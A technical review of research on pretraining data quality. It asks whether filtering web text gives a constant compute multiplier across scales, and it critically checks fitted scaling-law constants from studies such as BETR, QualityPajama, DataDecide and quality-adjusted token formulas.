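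One proposed definition of quality doesn't require a benchmark. A dataset is "better data-conditioned" than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second itself, after the same number of samples. This could not happen with unlimited data and perfect training, but cleaner text may be easier to learn from. The researchers who proposed this definition created text of varying quality by shuffling the tokens in some documents. Models trained on text with fewer shuffled documents usually did better, even on text with more of them. Classifier-filtered datasets showed no such pattern, so the classifier's score seems to measure style or subject more than quality in this sense.

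A filter that removes spam could fail this strict definition even if it produced a better model for every practical purpose, because the model would get worse at predicting spam. If a filter fails, the classifier's ranking isn't universal, but the benchmark gains may still be real.

### The case for a general notion of quality

BETR's results provide some of the best evidence that data quality can be general across benchmarks. Targeting the 39 benchmarks outside the core ten gave a compute multiplier over no filtering, measured on the core ten, of 3.1 with DCLM-RefinedWeb and 3.0 with Nemotron-CC. Targeting the core ten directly raised the multiplier to 4.7, so targeting other benchmarks had already produced most of the gain.

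Variety among the targets seems to matter. In two random orderings of the 39 benchmarks, going from one target to five didn't improve scores on the ten core tests, but adding more after that did. Text that is conventionally considered well written made a poor target by comparison. Targeting Wikipedia gave an average of 55.9%, about the same as no filtering, and targeting arXiv papers gave 52.6%. A set of mathematics questions gave 60.4% and the trusted text behind DCLM's filter gave 60.2%, close to the 60.9% from the 39 benchmarks. Format alone doesn't seem to explain the gain from these three targets. They all contain many questions and answers, but so does Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, which gave only 56.3%.

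The gain also didn't extend to every test. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the version of BETR that targeted the 39 benchmarks had a multiplier of 0.5 on PIQA and 0.7 on HellaSwag. On Nemotron-CC, the multipliers were 0.4 and 0.6. A developer who wanted a model with physical common sense, which PIQA tests, would have done better to train on the unfiltered pool, even though the average multiplier was about three.

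DCLM's filter did almost as well on the 39 benchmarks as the BETR version that targeted them, which further supports the idea of general quality. The two filters' selections from DCLM-RefinedWeb overlapped by only 32%. The selections from the two versions of BETR overlapped by 47%, but the resulting models had different strengths. There may be many good selections of web text rather than a single best set.

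Subject and format explain some of the differences between filters. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and searched for the best mixture for MMLU and for HellaSwag. The MMLU mixture had much more science and academic writing, while the HellaSwag mixture had more tutorials and pages about homes, hobbies and fashion. Copying FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats, without using its scores to choose pages, preserved up to 84% of its gain. This worked considerably less well for DCLM's filter, which suggests that DCLM's filter also detects quality differences between pages of the same kind.

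Wettig and colleagues also showed that developers can avoid some of the trade-offs between benchmarks. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens each. They chose the mix of topics and formats to suit both MMLU and HellaSwag, and used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to pick the best pages within each topic and format. Compared with using the classifier alone, this raised the HellaSwag score from 56.0% to 62.5% and barely changed MMLU, which went from 34.3% to 34.2%. PIQA, which they hadn't targeted, rose from 69.9% to 73.3%. FineWeb-Edu's weakness on HellaSwag therefore seems to come largely from the kinds of pages it excludes.

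Benchmarks may also disagree partly because models differ in how well their training has prepared them for each one. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that after all models receive the same fine-tuning for each benchmark, a single underlying factor accounts for nearly all the differences in their scores. A multiplier measured after such fine-tuning might vary much less from one benchmark to another. But the factor could largely reflect model size and total training compute, which filtering experiments hold fixed. Applying the same procedure to models that differ only in their training data would show whether a single factor also accounts for the effects of data quality.

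## Does the multiplier stay the same at larger scale?

Most controlled experiments behind published multipliers used models with at most a few billion parameters, trained on at most a few hundred billion tokens. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. A multiplier measured on small models applies to a run of that size only if it doesn't change with scale. The Chinchilla law gives an exact condition for the multiplier to stay the same.

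### The condition for a constant multiplier

Take the law for the reference text, L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, and mark the curated text's constants with a prime. If the multiplier is constant, D curated tokens always do the work of mD reference tokens. Replacing D with mD turns the data term into B/(mD)^β, which is the same as (B/m^β)/D^β. Curation therefore has to lower B to B′ = B/m^β and leave the other four constants alone. Solving for m gives

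m = (B/B′)^(1/β),

which contains neither N nor D.

If curation changes β as well, setting the two data terms equal gives

m = (B/B′)^(1/β) · D^(β′/β − 1).

The multiplier now grows as a power of D if β′ is larger than β, and shrinks if it is smaller.

Suppose instead that curation lowers only E, the floor on the loss. The reference run has to make up the difference through its data term, so

m = [1 − (E − E′) · D^β/B]^(−1/β).

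The bracket reaches zero when the data term B/D^β falls to E − E′. From then on, no amount of reference text can match the curated text's loss, so the multiplier is infinite. At a fixed model size, a change in A or α has the same effect as a change in E, because the model term doesn't depend on D.

The table shows four hypothetical datasets, calculated with the refitted Chinchilla constants. All four have a multiplier of 2 at 10 billion tokens.

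| Curated tokens | Only B falls | B changes, β rises by 0.02 | Only E falls, by 0.10 | B falls, E rises by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 2.0 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 trillion | 2.0 | 2.6 | No finite number | 1.1 |
| 10 trillion | 2.0 | 2.9 | No finite number | 0.5 |

In the last column, the curated text helps at first but eventually does harm. A filter that removes some kinds of writing entirely could cause this, because the model would never learn to predict them well. A small experiment could easily miss the problem. At 100 billion tokens, the losses for multipliers of 1.6 and 2.0 differ by only 0.011, which is less than the Chinchilla formula's average error in Everett and Qiu's data.

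### Filtering and noise in machine translation

The best evidence for a constant multiplier comes from translation. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained English-to-German models on up to 512 million sentence pairs, or about 28 billion tokens. At a fixed model size, they fitted the loss with

L = a · (1/D + C)^p,

where D is in millions of sentence pairs. The exponent p plays the role of β, and the loss levels off at a·C^p.

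The filtering experiment applied two filters to about 750 million sentence pairs from ParaCrawl, a public collection of translated web pages. Bicleaner, which uses rules and a classifier to detect bad translations, kept about 40% of the pairs. Contrastive data selection, which compares the predictions of two translation models, kept half. A single exponent of 0.278 fitted the unfiltered and both filtered datasets well, and all three curves leveled off at about the same loss.

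When both the exponent and the final loss are the same, the multiplier in this formula is (a/a′)^(1/p) at every scale. The published constants give 1.8 for Bicleaner and 1.5 for contrastive selection. Both are smaller than most multipliers reported for filtering web text.

Even here, the result depends on treating the final losses as exactly equal. The fitted losses are 0.98 for unfiltered text and 0.99 for Bicleaner. If those values are used instead, Bicleaner's multiplier falls from about 1.7 at 10 million filtered pairs to about 1.3 at 100 million. The experiment can't distinguish this decline from a constant 1.8.

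Bansal and colleagues also added artificial noise to clean data by replacing characters, deleting words and mismatching sentences. The exponent again stayed the same, but the loss at which the curve levels off changed. With noise in the German output, the fitted curve levels off at about 1.98, compared with 0.87 for clean data. According to these fits, a model trained on about a million clean pairs matches the best loss that any amount of this noisy data can give. When the noise is in the English input, matching that limit takes about 27 million clean pairs. The multiplier of clean text over noisy text therefore becomes infinite even though the exponents are equal.

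Back-translation, in which a model translates German sentences into English to create artificial training pairs, did change the exponent. It was about 0.19 for these pairs and 0.28 for human translations. While data is scarce, the multiplier of human translations over back-translated pairs would grow two- to threefold with every tenfold increase in data.

The paper warns that its finding of equal exponents may not hold for very different kinds of noise. Its results also come from translation, where the input sentence largely determines the output. Subramanyam and colleagues extended the noise experiments to language modeling and found that loss changed predictably with the amount of injected noise, and that moderate corruption did relatively little damage. But random noise is a poor model of what a web filter removes, because a quality classifier also changes the mix of subjects and styles.

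### Rankings from small models

Developers often choose a dataset by training small models on each candidate and picking the dataset that gives the best results. This works only if the ranking usually stays the same at larger scale. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 datasets, including C4, FineWeb-Edu, and several versions of Dolma and DCLM. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each dataset, with three random seeds. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on 100 billion tokens.

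When the datasets were compared in pairs by average accuracy on ten benchmarks, their ranking at 150 million parameters identified the better dataset at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The smaller models used about 2% as much compute as the larger ones. None of eight methods that extrapolated scaling laws from several small models made better decisions for the same compute.

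The success rate varied by benchmark. Small models predicted the winner on ARC-Easy with 0.001% of the target compute, while HellaSwag required much more. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark, models below the target size predicted the winner barely better than chance, and predictions improved only with partly trained models of the full target size. Scoring small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer improved predictions considerably. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests, this method picked the winner more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the target compute, or a model of about 10 million parameters.

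A ranking from one small model size could not have predicted results this well if datasets often overtook each other as models grew. Yet Magnusson and colleagues also report that the measured curves cross frequently, but that they could rarely tell a true crossing from noise. Scores from repeated one-billion-parameter runs had standard deviations of up to two percentage points for some datasets, so some of the wrong predictions must come from noise, either in the small models' scores or in those of the large models used to determine the right answer.

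The ranking can also stay the same while the multiplier changes a lot. If one dataset's multiplier over another fell from 4 to 1.2 between the two sizes, the small models' ranking would still be correct. The experiment also stopped at a billion parameters. Because it always increased model size and training tokens together, it can't show which of the two causes a change.

### Exponents and coefficients in QualityPajama

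To measure how curation changes each constant in the scaling law, Ardalani and colleagues built 23 datasets, called QualityPajama, from about 3 trillion tokens of lightly processed English web text. Nine contained text rewritten by a language model. They made the other 14 by applying filters in sequence to remove material such as offensive pages, pages with code or placeholder text, and duplicates. They trained more than 2,000 models, from 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured loss on many kinds of text from outside the training data.

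All five constants changed. The exponent α rose when the team removed offensive pages, fell when they removed garbled ones, and rose again after deduplication. The fitted curves for different datasets often crossed, and the team advises against choosing a dataset from small experiments. At the compute used for Llama 3.1, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed between datasets by up to a factor of 182.

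That last result is hard to reconcile with *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which found a ratio of 10 to 12 for every filter it tested. One reason may be that the factor of 182 is an extrapolation. The filtering runs used at most 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10²¹ operations, while training Llama 3.1 took almost 4 × 10²⁵.

Some crossings occur at even larger scales. One filter in the suite used PageRank, a measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. According to the published constants, training on pages with high PageRank scores gives a higher loss than training on the dataset they came from until well beyond 10³⁰ operations.

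The fits also show signs of a common statistical problem, in which a coefficient and its exponent are hard to estimate separately. Across the filtered datasets, the rank correlation was 0.96 between B and β and 0.88 between A and α. Ardalani and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, since a larger exponent helps but a larger coefficient hurts. But over a limited range of D, raising B and β together leaves the curve almost unchanged, so fitting errors alone would produce the same correlation.

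The study's fits give conflicting results for deduplication. In the main results, removing exact duplicates lowers β from 0.171 to 0.156, which should make the multiplier shrink with scale. But in an appendix table, β rises from 0.195 to 0.209, which should make the multiplier grow.

The rewriting experiments look more reliable because they ran to 200 billion tokens and their published values of E, between 1.41 and 1.53, are close to what other studies find. For a mixture of one-third question-and-answer rewrites and two-thirds web text, β was 0.341, compared with 0.321 for web text alone. Considering only the data term, the multiplier rises from 2.8 at 10 billion tokens to 3.7 at 1 trillion, so a real change in the exponent can have only a mild effect.

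### A hundredfold gain from deduplication

The largest multiplier in the study is for exact deduplication. Ardalani and colleagues report that deduplication kept 83% of the data and made training 100 times more compute-efficient.

A simple calculation suggests a much smaller gain. If the removed copies, which made up 17% of the data, were useless but harmless, a model would need 1/0.83, or about 1.2, times as many tokens of the original text. A multiplier above 1.2 requires the copies to do harm, for example by leading the model to memorize them at the expense of other text, and a multiplier of 100 would require an enormous amount of harm.

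Before deduplication, the fitted constants are A = 3,211.52, B = 442.27, α = 0.39, β = 0.171 and E = 0.50. After deduplication, they are A = 2,471.57, B = 157.26, α = 0.34, β = 0.156 and E = 0.05. The table gives the resulting compute multiplier for compute-optimal models, first with the fitted values of E and then with the same E for both datasets, to show how much of the gain comes from the difference in E.

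| Compute for the deduplicated run | Multiplier, fitted E | Multiplier, equal E |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ operations | 13 | 6 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 18 | 3 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 120 | 1.4 |
| 10³⁰ operations | Millions | 0.7 |

Rounding in the published constants could change most of these figures by a factor of two or three. Even so, the multiplier reaches 100 only at tens of thousands of times the compute of the largest filtering run. Mlodozeniec and Frei's equally good fits already differed by a factor of at least 14 over a much shorter extrapolation.

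The last column shows that the gain at large scale depends almost entirely on the difference in E, the experiment's least certain constant. If the E values are equal, the multiplier shrinks as compute grows, and deduplication eventually makes the model worse. This isn't a proper refit, since forcing E to be equal would also change the other constants.

A value of 0.05 for E is also implausible. It means that a perfect model would typically give the correct next token a probability of 95%. No model could predict ordinary English that well, because writers have choices about what to say next. The refitted Chinchilla value of 1.82 corresponds to a probability of 16%.

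Ardalani and colleagues examine this problem in an appendix. They fitted the standard formula to 299 combinations of training and test text, and E came out below 0.1 in 59% of them. They consider such values incompatible with theory and count those fits as failures. The failure rate was 82% for combinations with fewer than 30 training runs and 26% for those with more than 45. The fit behind the hundredfold claim fails by this criterion.

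They then refitted the curves with a penalty that pulls E toward a value estimated from the word frequencies of the training and test text. This reduced the failures to 3.3%, and the constants still differed consistently between datasets. The refit is reasonable evidence that curation changes more than B, but it doesn't support the factor of 100, which comes from the original fits.

The losses also look odd within the measured range. At 10²¹ operations, the constants imply a loss of about 6.4 before deduplication and 4.8 after it. If these are ordinary losses per token, removing exact copies made the correct token almost five times more probable. The constants for web text in the rewriting experiments give about 3.7 at the same compute. The test text may have been different, but neither filtered dataset seems to have produced a normal learning curve.

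The reported gains also don't multiply correctly. The study reports that its most aggressive deduplication, which also removes near-copies, needs 10 times less compute than exact deduplication and 300 times less than none. If exact deduplication saves a factor of 100 over none, the total should be 1,000. Ratios measured at the same loss always multiply, and a constant multiplier would be the same at every loss. So either the multiplier changes and the figures come from different points on the curves, or the readings are very rough.

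### The best share of the pool to keep

More convincing evidence against a constant multiplier comes from varying the strictness of a single filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* trained models on the top 3%, 10% and 30% of Nemotron-CC, as ranked by its benchmark-targeted filter, BETR, and on the whole pool. It then estimated the benchmark accuracy of models trained on each dataset at compute-optimal settings.

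Keeping 3% was best below about 10²¹ operations, and keeping 10% was best at around 10²². The fitted curves predict that 30% becomes best beyond 10²³. The team summarized the trend as

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.25,

where F is the best percentage to keep and C is the training compute. The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ operations and 22% at 10²³, roughly in line with the 3% and 30% chosen from the four tested options.

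The top 3% is worth more per token than the top 10% in small runs and less in larger ones, so these datasets can't all have constant multipliers relative to the whole pool. If they did, the dataset with the highest multiplier would perform best at every scale.

Repetition can't explain the reversal. A strict filter leaves less data, so a long run has to repeat it sooner. Earlier work on models that match images with captions found a similar pattern, but those models were trained on the same data many times. Here, the top 3% of Nemotron-CC still contained about 190 billion tokens, and the longest run in the scaling experiments used 152 billion, so no run had to repeat any text. The team suggests that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied text.

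The change from 3% to 10% happened within the range of the experiments, which covered about 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations. The change to 30% is an extrapolation, and it didn't appear everywhere:

- On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the best share grew only as C^0.14, and the prediction for 10²³ operations was 10%.
- With the model size fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the best share of Nemotron-CC grew as D^0.13, and 30% didn't become best at any budget below 10²⁴.

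At frontier scale, the best share of data to keep differs greatly between the two pools. At 4 × 10²⁵ operations, about the compute used to train Llama 3.1, it is 100% under the Nemotron-CC formula and about 23% under the DCLM-RefinedWeb formula. The team expects a simple power law to fail as the share approaches 100%.

The fixed-size result suggests that model size matters at least as much as the number of tokens. A developer who trains a small model for a very long time may still want a fairly strict filter.

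Even 53 models per dataset weren't enough to determine which constants in the scaling law cause the reversal. On ARC-Easy, β was 0.36 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.48) for the whole pool and 0.50 (0.44 to 0.58) for the top 10%, while E rose from 0.38 to 0.51 bits per byte. These estimates would fit a filter that speeds up learning at first but limits the final result, though the intervals for β overlap and those for E overlap even more.

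### Using multipliers from small models

Multipliers from small models are better for choosing between datasets than for predicting savings in a large run. In the BETR experiment, a strict filter's advantage over a looser one shrinks as models grow, so a strict filter's multiplier measured at 10²⁰ operations is probably too high for a compute-optimal run at 10²⁵. For rewritten text, the QualityPajama mixtures suggest that a multiplier measured at small scale may be too low for a larger run.

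The score difference between curated and unfiltered text can shrink even if the multiplier stays the same. On Nemotron-CC, models trained on BETR's top 10% scored 5.1 points higher than models trained on unfiltered text after 140 billion tokens, and 2.6 points higher after 1.4 trillion. The first difference corresponds to a token multiplier of about nine. To close the second, the unfiltered model would need at least three times as many tokens if its score kept rising at the same rate per tenfold increase in text. Its score would probably rise more slowly, so the true multiplier could be well above three, possibly even nine. Finding out would require training a model on 10 trillion or more unfiltered tokens.

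A test that needs less compute is to measure the multiplier at several scales within the compute budget. Researchers can leave out the largest runs and fit the remaining curated and reference runs twice, first letting only B differ between the two datasets and then letting all the constants differ. They can then check which fit better predicts the largest runs. If the fit where only B differs does as well as the other, a constant multiplier is a reasonable working assumption near those scales.

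The test detects some kinds of change better than others. If β differs by 0.02, the multiplier changes by only about 13% for each tenfold increase in tokens, so missing the difference causes only a limited error. A small difference in E matters much more. If curation lowers E by 0.05 and changes nothing else, the multiplier is 1.4 at 10 billion tokens, 2.2 at 100 billion and 11 at 1 trillion, and it becomes infinite at about 4.3 trillion. Small runs give the least information about E, so they may not reveal such a difference.

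## Can a formula predict effective tokens from the text itself?

Measuring a multiplier at several scales takes dozens of training runs for every candidate dataset. Calculating it from the text with a formula would take far less compute. Three papers propose formulas that replace D, the number of training tokens, with a count adjusted for quality. One bases the adjustment on how compressible and predictable the text is, one on the share of undamaged documents, and one on scores from quality classifiers.

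### Compression and predictability

Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, define effective tokens as

D_q = D · exp(c₁ · diversity + c₂ · syntheticity).

Diversity is the size of the text after compression with gzip, a common file-compression program, divided by its original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so it gets a low score. Syntheticity is the typical probability that Llama-2 7B chat gives to each token, calculated as the reciprocal of the text's perplexity under that model. It was about 0.03 for ordinary web text and 0.12 for text rewritten by a language model. The team put D_q into a formula shaped like the Chinchilla law to predict average accuracy on eight common-sense benchmarks instead of loss.

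They fitted the constants to 210 training runs, which covered seven model sizes from 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters, three kinds of text, and ten amounts of each kind, from 10% to 100% of the full set. The first kind was a random sample of RefinedWeb, the second was web text selected for its resemblance to the eight benchmarks, and the third was selected text that Llama-3-70B had rewritten.

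The fit gave c₁ = −12.8 and c₂ = 0.64. With these constants, a rewritten token is worth 2.9 tokens of the full random sample. Nearly all of this comes from compression, since the syntheticity term contributes a factor of only 1.06.

The negative c₁ means that the formula gives less diverse text a higher value. Each token in a file that repeats one word endlessly would be worth at least 100 web tokens, because the file compresses to almost nothing. This extreme case shows that compressibility can't be what makes text valuable. More likely, the most compressible text in this experiment was also the best suited to the benchmarks. The rewriting prompt specified a common-sense reasoning problem with its answer, which is close to what the benchmarks contain. With only three kinds of text, the fit can't separate the effect of compressibility from the effect of similarity to the benchmarks.

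The diversity score is also unstable. It was 0.46 for the 90% random sample and 0.36 for the full one, although the two must share most of their text. According to the formula, a token in the full sample is therefore worth 3.6 times as much as a token in the 90% sample. Measured against the 90% sample, the multiplier for rewritten text is 10 instead of 2.9.

### What the correlation of 0.83 measures

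Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between predicted and measured accuracy. They calculated it on the runs used to fit the constants, so it doesn't show how well the formula would predict the value of a new dataset.

Much of the correlation probably comes from model size. With the published constants, going from 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters raises the predicted accuracy by 12 percentage points, while replacing 11 billion random tokens with the same number of rewritten ones raises it by less than one point. The paper compares four versions of the quality adjustment, but a comparison with a formula that has no adjustment would be more informative.

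The paper also gives an R² of 0.45 for the chosen version, meaning it explains 45% of the variation in accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation. The constants A, B and E can shift and scale the predictions freely, so at the best least-squares fit R² should equal the squared correlation, 0.69. Either the two figures describe different data or the fitting routine stopped too early.

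Heavy repetition of the training data makes the results harder to interpret. Every model trained for 100,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens, regardless of how much text it had. The paper reports between 9.5 and 48 passes over the data, but dividing 105 billion by the 250 million tokens in the smallest rewritten set gives about 420 passes. A 350-million-parameter model trained on that set had a loss of 0.05 on its training text and 18.6 on the evaluation text, so it had memorized the set.

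Because D counts only unique tokens, D_q reflects both how useful a text is and how useful it remains when repeated. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that repetition can increase effective data only up to a limit, so a fixed factor can't describe the second effect.

At least two of the 210 results also appear to be in the wrong place. The 25-million-parameter model's losses and accuracies on the two smallest random samples are identical to those listed for the two smallest rewritten sets.

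### Quality as the share of undamaged documents

Subramanyam and colleagues avoided some of these problems by controlling quality directly. They start with clean text, assign it a quality of Q = 1, and damage a known share of the documents. If they damage 25% of them, Q is 0.75. Their law is

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E.

The language-modeling experiment used 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4, each at seven quality levels from 1 down to 0.5. It replaced half the tokens in each damaged document with random ones and trained a small Llama-style model three times on each combination of dataset size and quality, for 63 runs. A parallel experiment on English-to-German translation used up to 2 million sentence pairs and replaced half the tokens in each damaged pair with blanks. Each experiment used only one model size, so neither tests the law's N term.

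The law doesn't state effective tokens directly, but they follow from rewriting the data term as

B/(D^β · Q^γ) = B/(D · Q^(γ/β))^β.

The dataset therefore has D · Q^(γ/β) effective tokens. The table shows the fitted values and what they imply for a dataset in which half the documents are damaged.

| Task | γ | β | γ/β | Value relative to clean text at Q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | 0.401 | 0.396 | 1.01 | 50% |
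| Language modeling, tested on unseen data | 0.337 | 0.391 | 0.86 | 55% |
| Translation | 0.173 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 62% |

The paper states that effective data falls "sublinearly with quality" because γ is below one, and that models are therefore more robust than theory predicts. But the theoretical exponents it cites (about one for simple noise and two for wrong labels) describe effective tokens, so they should be compared with γ/β rather than γ, a conversion the paper's appendix makes when deriving the law. For language modeling on the original test text, effective tokens fall almost exactly in proportion to Q, as the simplest theory predicts. The decline is clearly sublinear only for translation.

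A proportional decline is also less robust than it sounds. At Q = 0.5, the dataset loses half its value although only a quarter of its tokens are random. In effect, the damaged documents contribute nothing, even though half of their tokens are intact.

The table below uses the published losses to check the law, comparing the predicted and measured increases in loss when half the documents are damaged. The last column gives the value of the damaged dataset according to a curve through the clean runs.

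| Training tokens | Predicted increase | Measured increase | Value relative to clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.310 | 0.298 | 50% |
| 1 billion | 0.125 | 0.129 | 49% |
| 10 billion | 0.050 | 0.087 | 34% |

The law works well up to a billion tokens but underestimates the harm from damaged text at 10 billion. Repeated runs at that size differed by at most 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the gap. A separate curve through the half-damaged runs levels off at a loss floor of 3.50, compared with 3.41 for clean text. Each curve has three constants and passes through three points, so these floors are rough estimates. They agree with the translation experiments of Bansal and colleagues, in which noise also raised the final loss. If damage does raise the floor, the damaged text's value keeps falling as D grows, and no fixed Q can describe it.

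### Random tokens and real web text

How much random tokens raise a model's loss depends on where they appear. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added sequences of random tokens to 8 billion tokens of web text and trained models of GPT-2's size. When random tokens made up 20% of the data, loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. In the C4 experiments, 20% of the tokens were also random at Q = 0.6, but loss rose by 1.9% with 10 billion tokens and 5.1% with 100 million.

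The comparison is rough because the runs differ in length and in other ways, but there is good reason to expect a difference. Ru and colleagues kept the nonsense separate from real text, so learning it hardly interferes with predicting real sentences. A random token in the middle of a sentence also corrupts the context used to predict the intact tokens after it.

Neither kind of noise looks much like the text a quality filter removes. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prints examples from the lowest-scoring fifth of a web pool, including an advertisement for handmade wall hangings and a forum post from someone who wants to buy a device for copying video games. A model can learn ordinary English from both, but few facts. The damaged-document definition would give the advertisement a quality of one.

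Subramanyam and colleagues defend random swaps by showing that documents with more swaps have embeddings less similar to the originals. This confirms that the swaps destroy meaning, but it doesn't show that poor web pages differ from good ones in the same way.

For real datasets, they suggest setting Q = e^(−Δ), where Δ is a weighted sum of several measures of deficiency. Users have to choose the weights by judgment or from preliminary ablations, so the formula doesn't remove the need for training runs. Even the sign of a weight can be unclear. Their formula counts syntheticity as a deficiency. They present the formula from Chang and colleagues as a special case, but in that formula's published fit, text is worth more when it is more synthetic.

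### Adding up information across quality bands

Liu and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, studied real differences in web text. They scored a deduplicated pool of 3.7 trillion tokens with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, averaged the two scores, and divided the pool into six bands, from the top 5% to the bottom 20%. They built training sets that mixed the bands in different proportions. To favor the best band, they had to repeat it, up to about 16 times in one run.

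Their formula adds up the information that a model gains from each band d:

I = Σ f_d · M_d · log K · (1 − e^(−λ · R_d / log K)).

M_d is the number of unique tokens from the band, R_d is how many times the model reads them on average, and K is the total number of training tokens. The weight f_d is the information per token. The part in parentheses rises toward one as R_d grows, so each extra pass adds less than the one before. The rate λ increases with model size, which means that larger models use up repeated text sooner. Loss then follows from a power law,

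L = 3.7373 · I^(−0.0441).

The weights have the form f_d = e^(−0.922d), with d = 0 for the top band (the top 5%). A token therefore carries 2.5 times as much information as one from the next band down, and a token from the top band carries 40 times as much as one from the fifth. The classifiers provide the ranking, but 0.922 comes from training runs.

The team fitted the formula to 27 runs, which covered three mixtures and nine model sizes from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It searched for the constants that made the ranking by information agree best with the ranking by loss. The loss is an average over five benchmarks, including ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, so the weights reflect usefulness for those tests.

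Across unseen mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on as many as 425 billion tokens, the formula's predictions of loss were off by 0.15% on average and 0.96% at most. Because loss changes slowly with information, these correspond to errors of about 3.5% and 24% in I. An ordinary scaling law based on compute alone predicted too low a loss for large runs with repeated text. The team also used the formula to search for the best mixture for a 2.5-billion-parameter model, and the resulting model had a lower loss than those trained on the other mixtures tested.

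Part of this accuracy comes from predicting the effect of scale, which is easier than predicting the effect of quality. Comparing mixtures at one model size is a better test of the quality weights. For 25 unseen mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, so the formula explains about 58% of the variation. That is enough to narrow down a list of candidates, but it leaves a substantial part unexplained. The 0.76 is stronger evidence than the 0.83 above because the formula had not been fitted to these mixtures.

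The weights also carried over to another web dataset. When the team refitted the formula on RefinedWeb, the constant was 0.93 instead of 0.922, and the average error on a held-out mixture was 0.24%.

An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the weights may overstate the value of the top band. It has the same scores as the NAG study for models trained on random RefinedWeb text and on the top 20% by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but it also includes a model trained on the top 5%. Going from random text to the top 20% raised the average score by 4.2 points, and going on to the top 5% added only 0.9. By the fitted weights, the first step multiplies the information per token by 3.4 and the second by 1.8, so the second gain should have been about half the first. The weights were fitted to an average of two classifiers rather than this one alone, so the mismatch is only weak evidence against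 them.

The ratios between weights aren't token multipliers at a fixed model size, because model size and training tokens increased together in the runs used for fitting. Those runs all had the same degree of overtraining, which means training beyond the compute-optimal number of tokens. A mixture with twice the information per token therefore matches a run with roughly twice the tokens and a larger model. When the team trained on many more tokens per parameter, the results fell on a separate, nearly parallel curve, so information alone evidently doesn't determine the loss. The curve's height has to be measured again for each degree of overtraining.

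### Does quality act only through D?

In all three formulas, quality changes only how much each token counts. The QualityPajama experiments by Ardalani and colleagues are evidence against this, since every constant in the scaling law changed with the data.

The first two formulas add the terms for N and D, so for a given pair of datasets, better text should improve the result by the same amount at every model size. In Chang and colleagues' results, however, the advantage of the full set of selected text over the full random sample shrank from 3.1 percentage points at 75 million parameters to 2.0 at 125 million, 1.4 at 500 million and 0.6 at 1.5 billion. They note that quality matters more for small models, but their formula can't produce that pattern. Repetition may be partly responsible, because the selected set was smaller and the larger models may have memorized more of it.

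Other researchers relate data quality to model size. *ScalingFilter* (2024) scores a document by how much better a larger model predicts it than a smaller one, on the theory that extra parameters improve predictions more on good text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adjusts only the data term, but makes the value of a repeated or synthetic token depend on model size, tokens per parameter, and the number of such tokens.

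Compressibility may also affect the exponents. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, generated artificial languages from increasingly complex grammars and fitted a separate scaling law to each. As the text became harder to compress, α fell from 1.05 to 0.56 and β from 1.31 to 0.14. The individual constants are unreliable because the runs used at most 100 million tokens and one fit put E at −1,693, although a loss can't be negative. But if β does depend on compressibility, a factor based on gzip can't be the same at every scale.

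*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict scaling from two properties of a dataset's text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, roughly as n^(−c). The second is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. After n tokens of context, the uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as n^(−g).

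A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√D. Setting n^(−c) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest useful distance, n = D^(1/(2c)). Substituting this into n^(−g) gives an excess loss proportional to

D^(−g/(2c)).

The data exponent is therefore g/(2c), with no constants fitted to the scaling curve. The prediction matched the measured curves on TinyStories (machine-written children's stories, g = 0.325) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles, g = 0.265).

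We can't yet calculate multipliers from the theory. Cagnetta and colleagues had to train models to estimate g, and they measured loss on text from the same source as the training data, whereas calculating a multiplier requires comparing models trained on different data on the same test. But if a filter changes g/(2c), the multiplier has to change with D.

A direct test of the shared assumption would vary N and D independently on both curated and reference text. If quality acts only through D, a single multiplier should line up the curves at every model size, including sizes left out of the fit. None of the three papers includes such a test. Two of the experiments used one model size per task or increased model size and tokens together, and the third repeated its data heavily.

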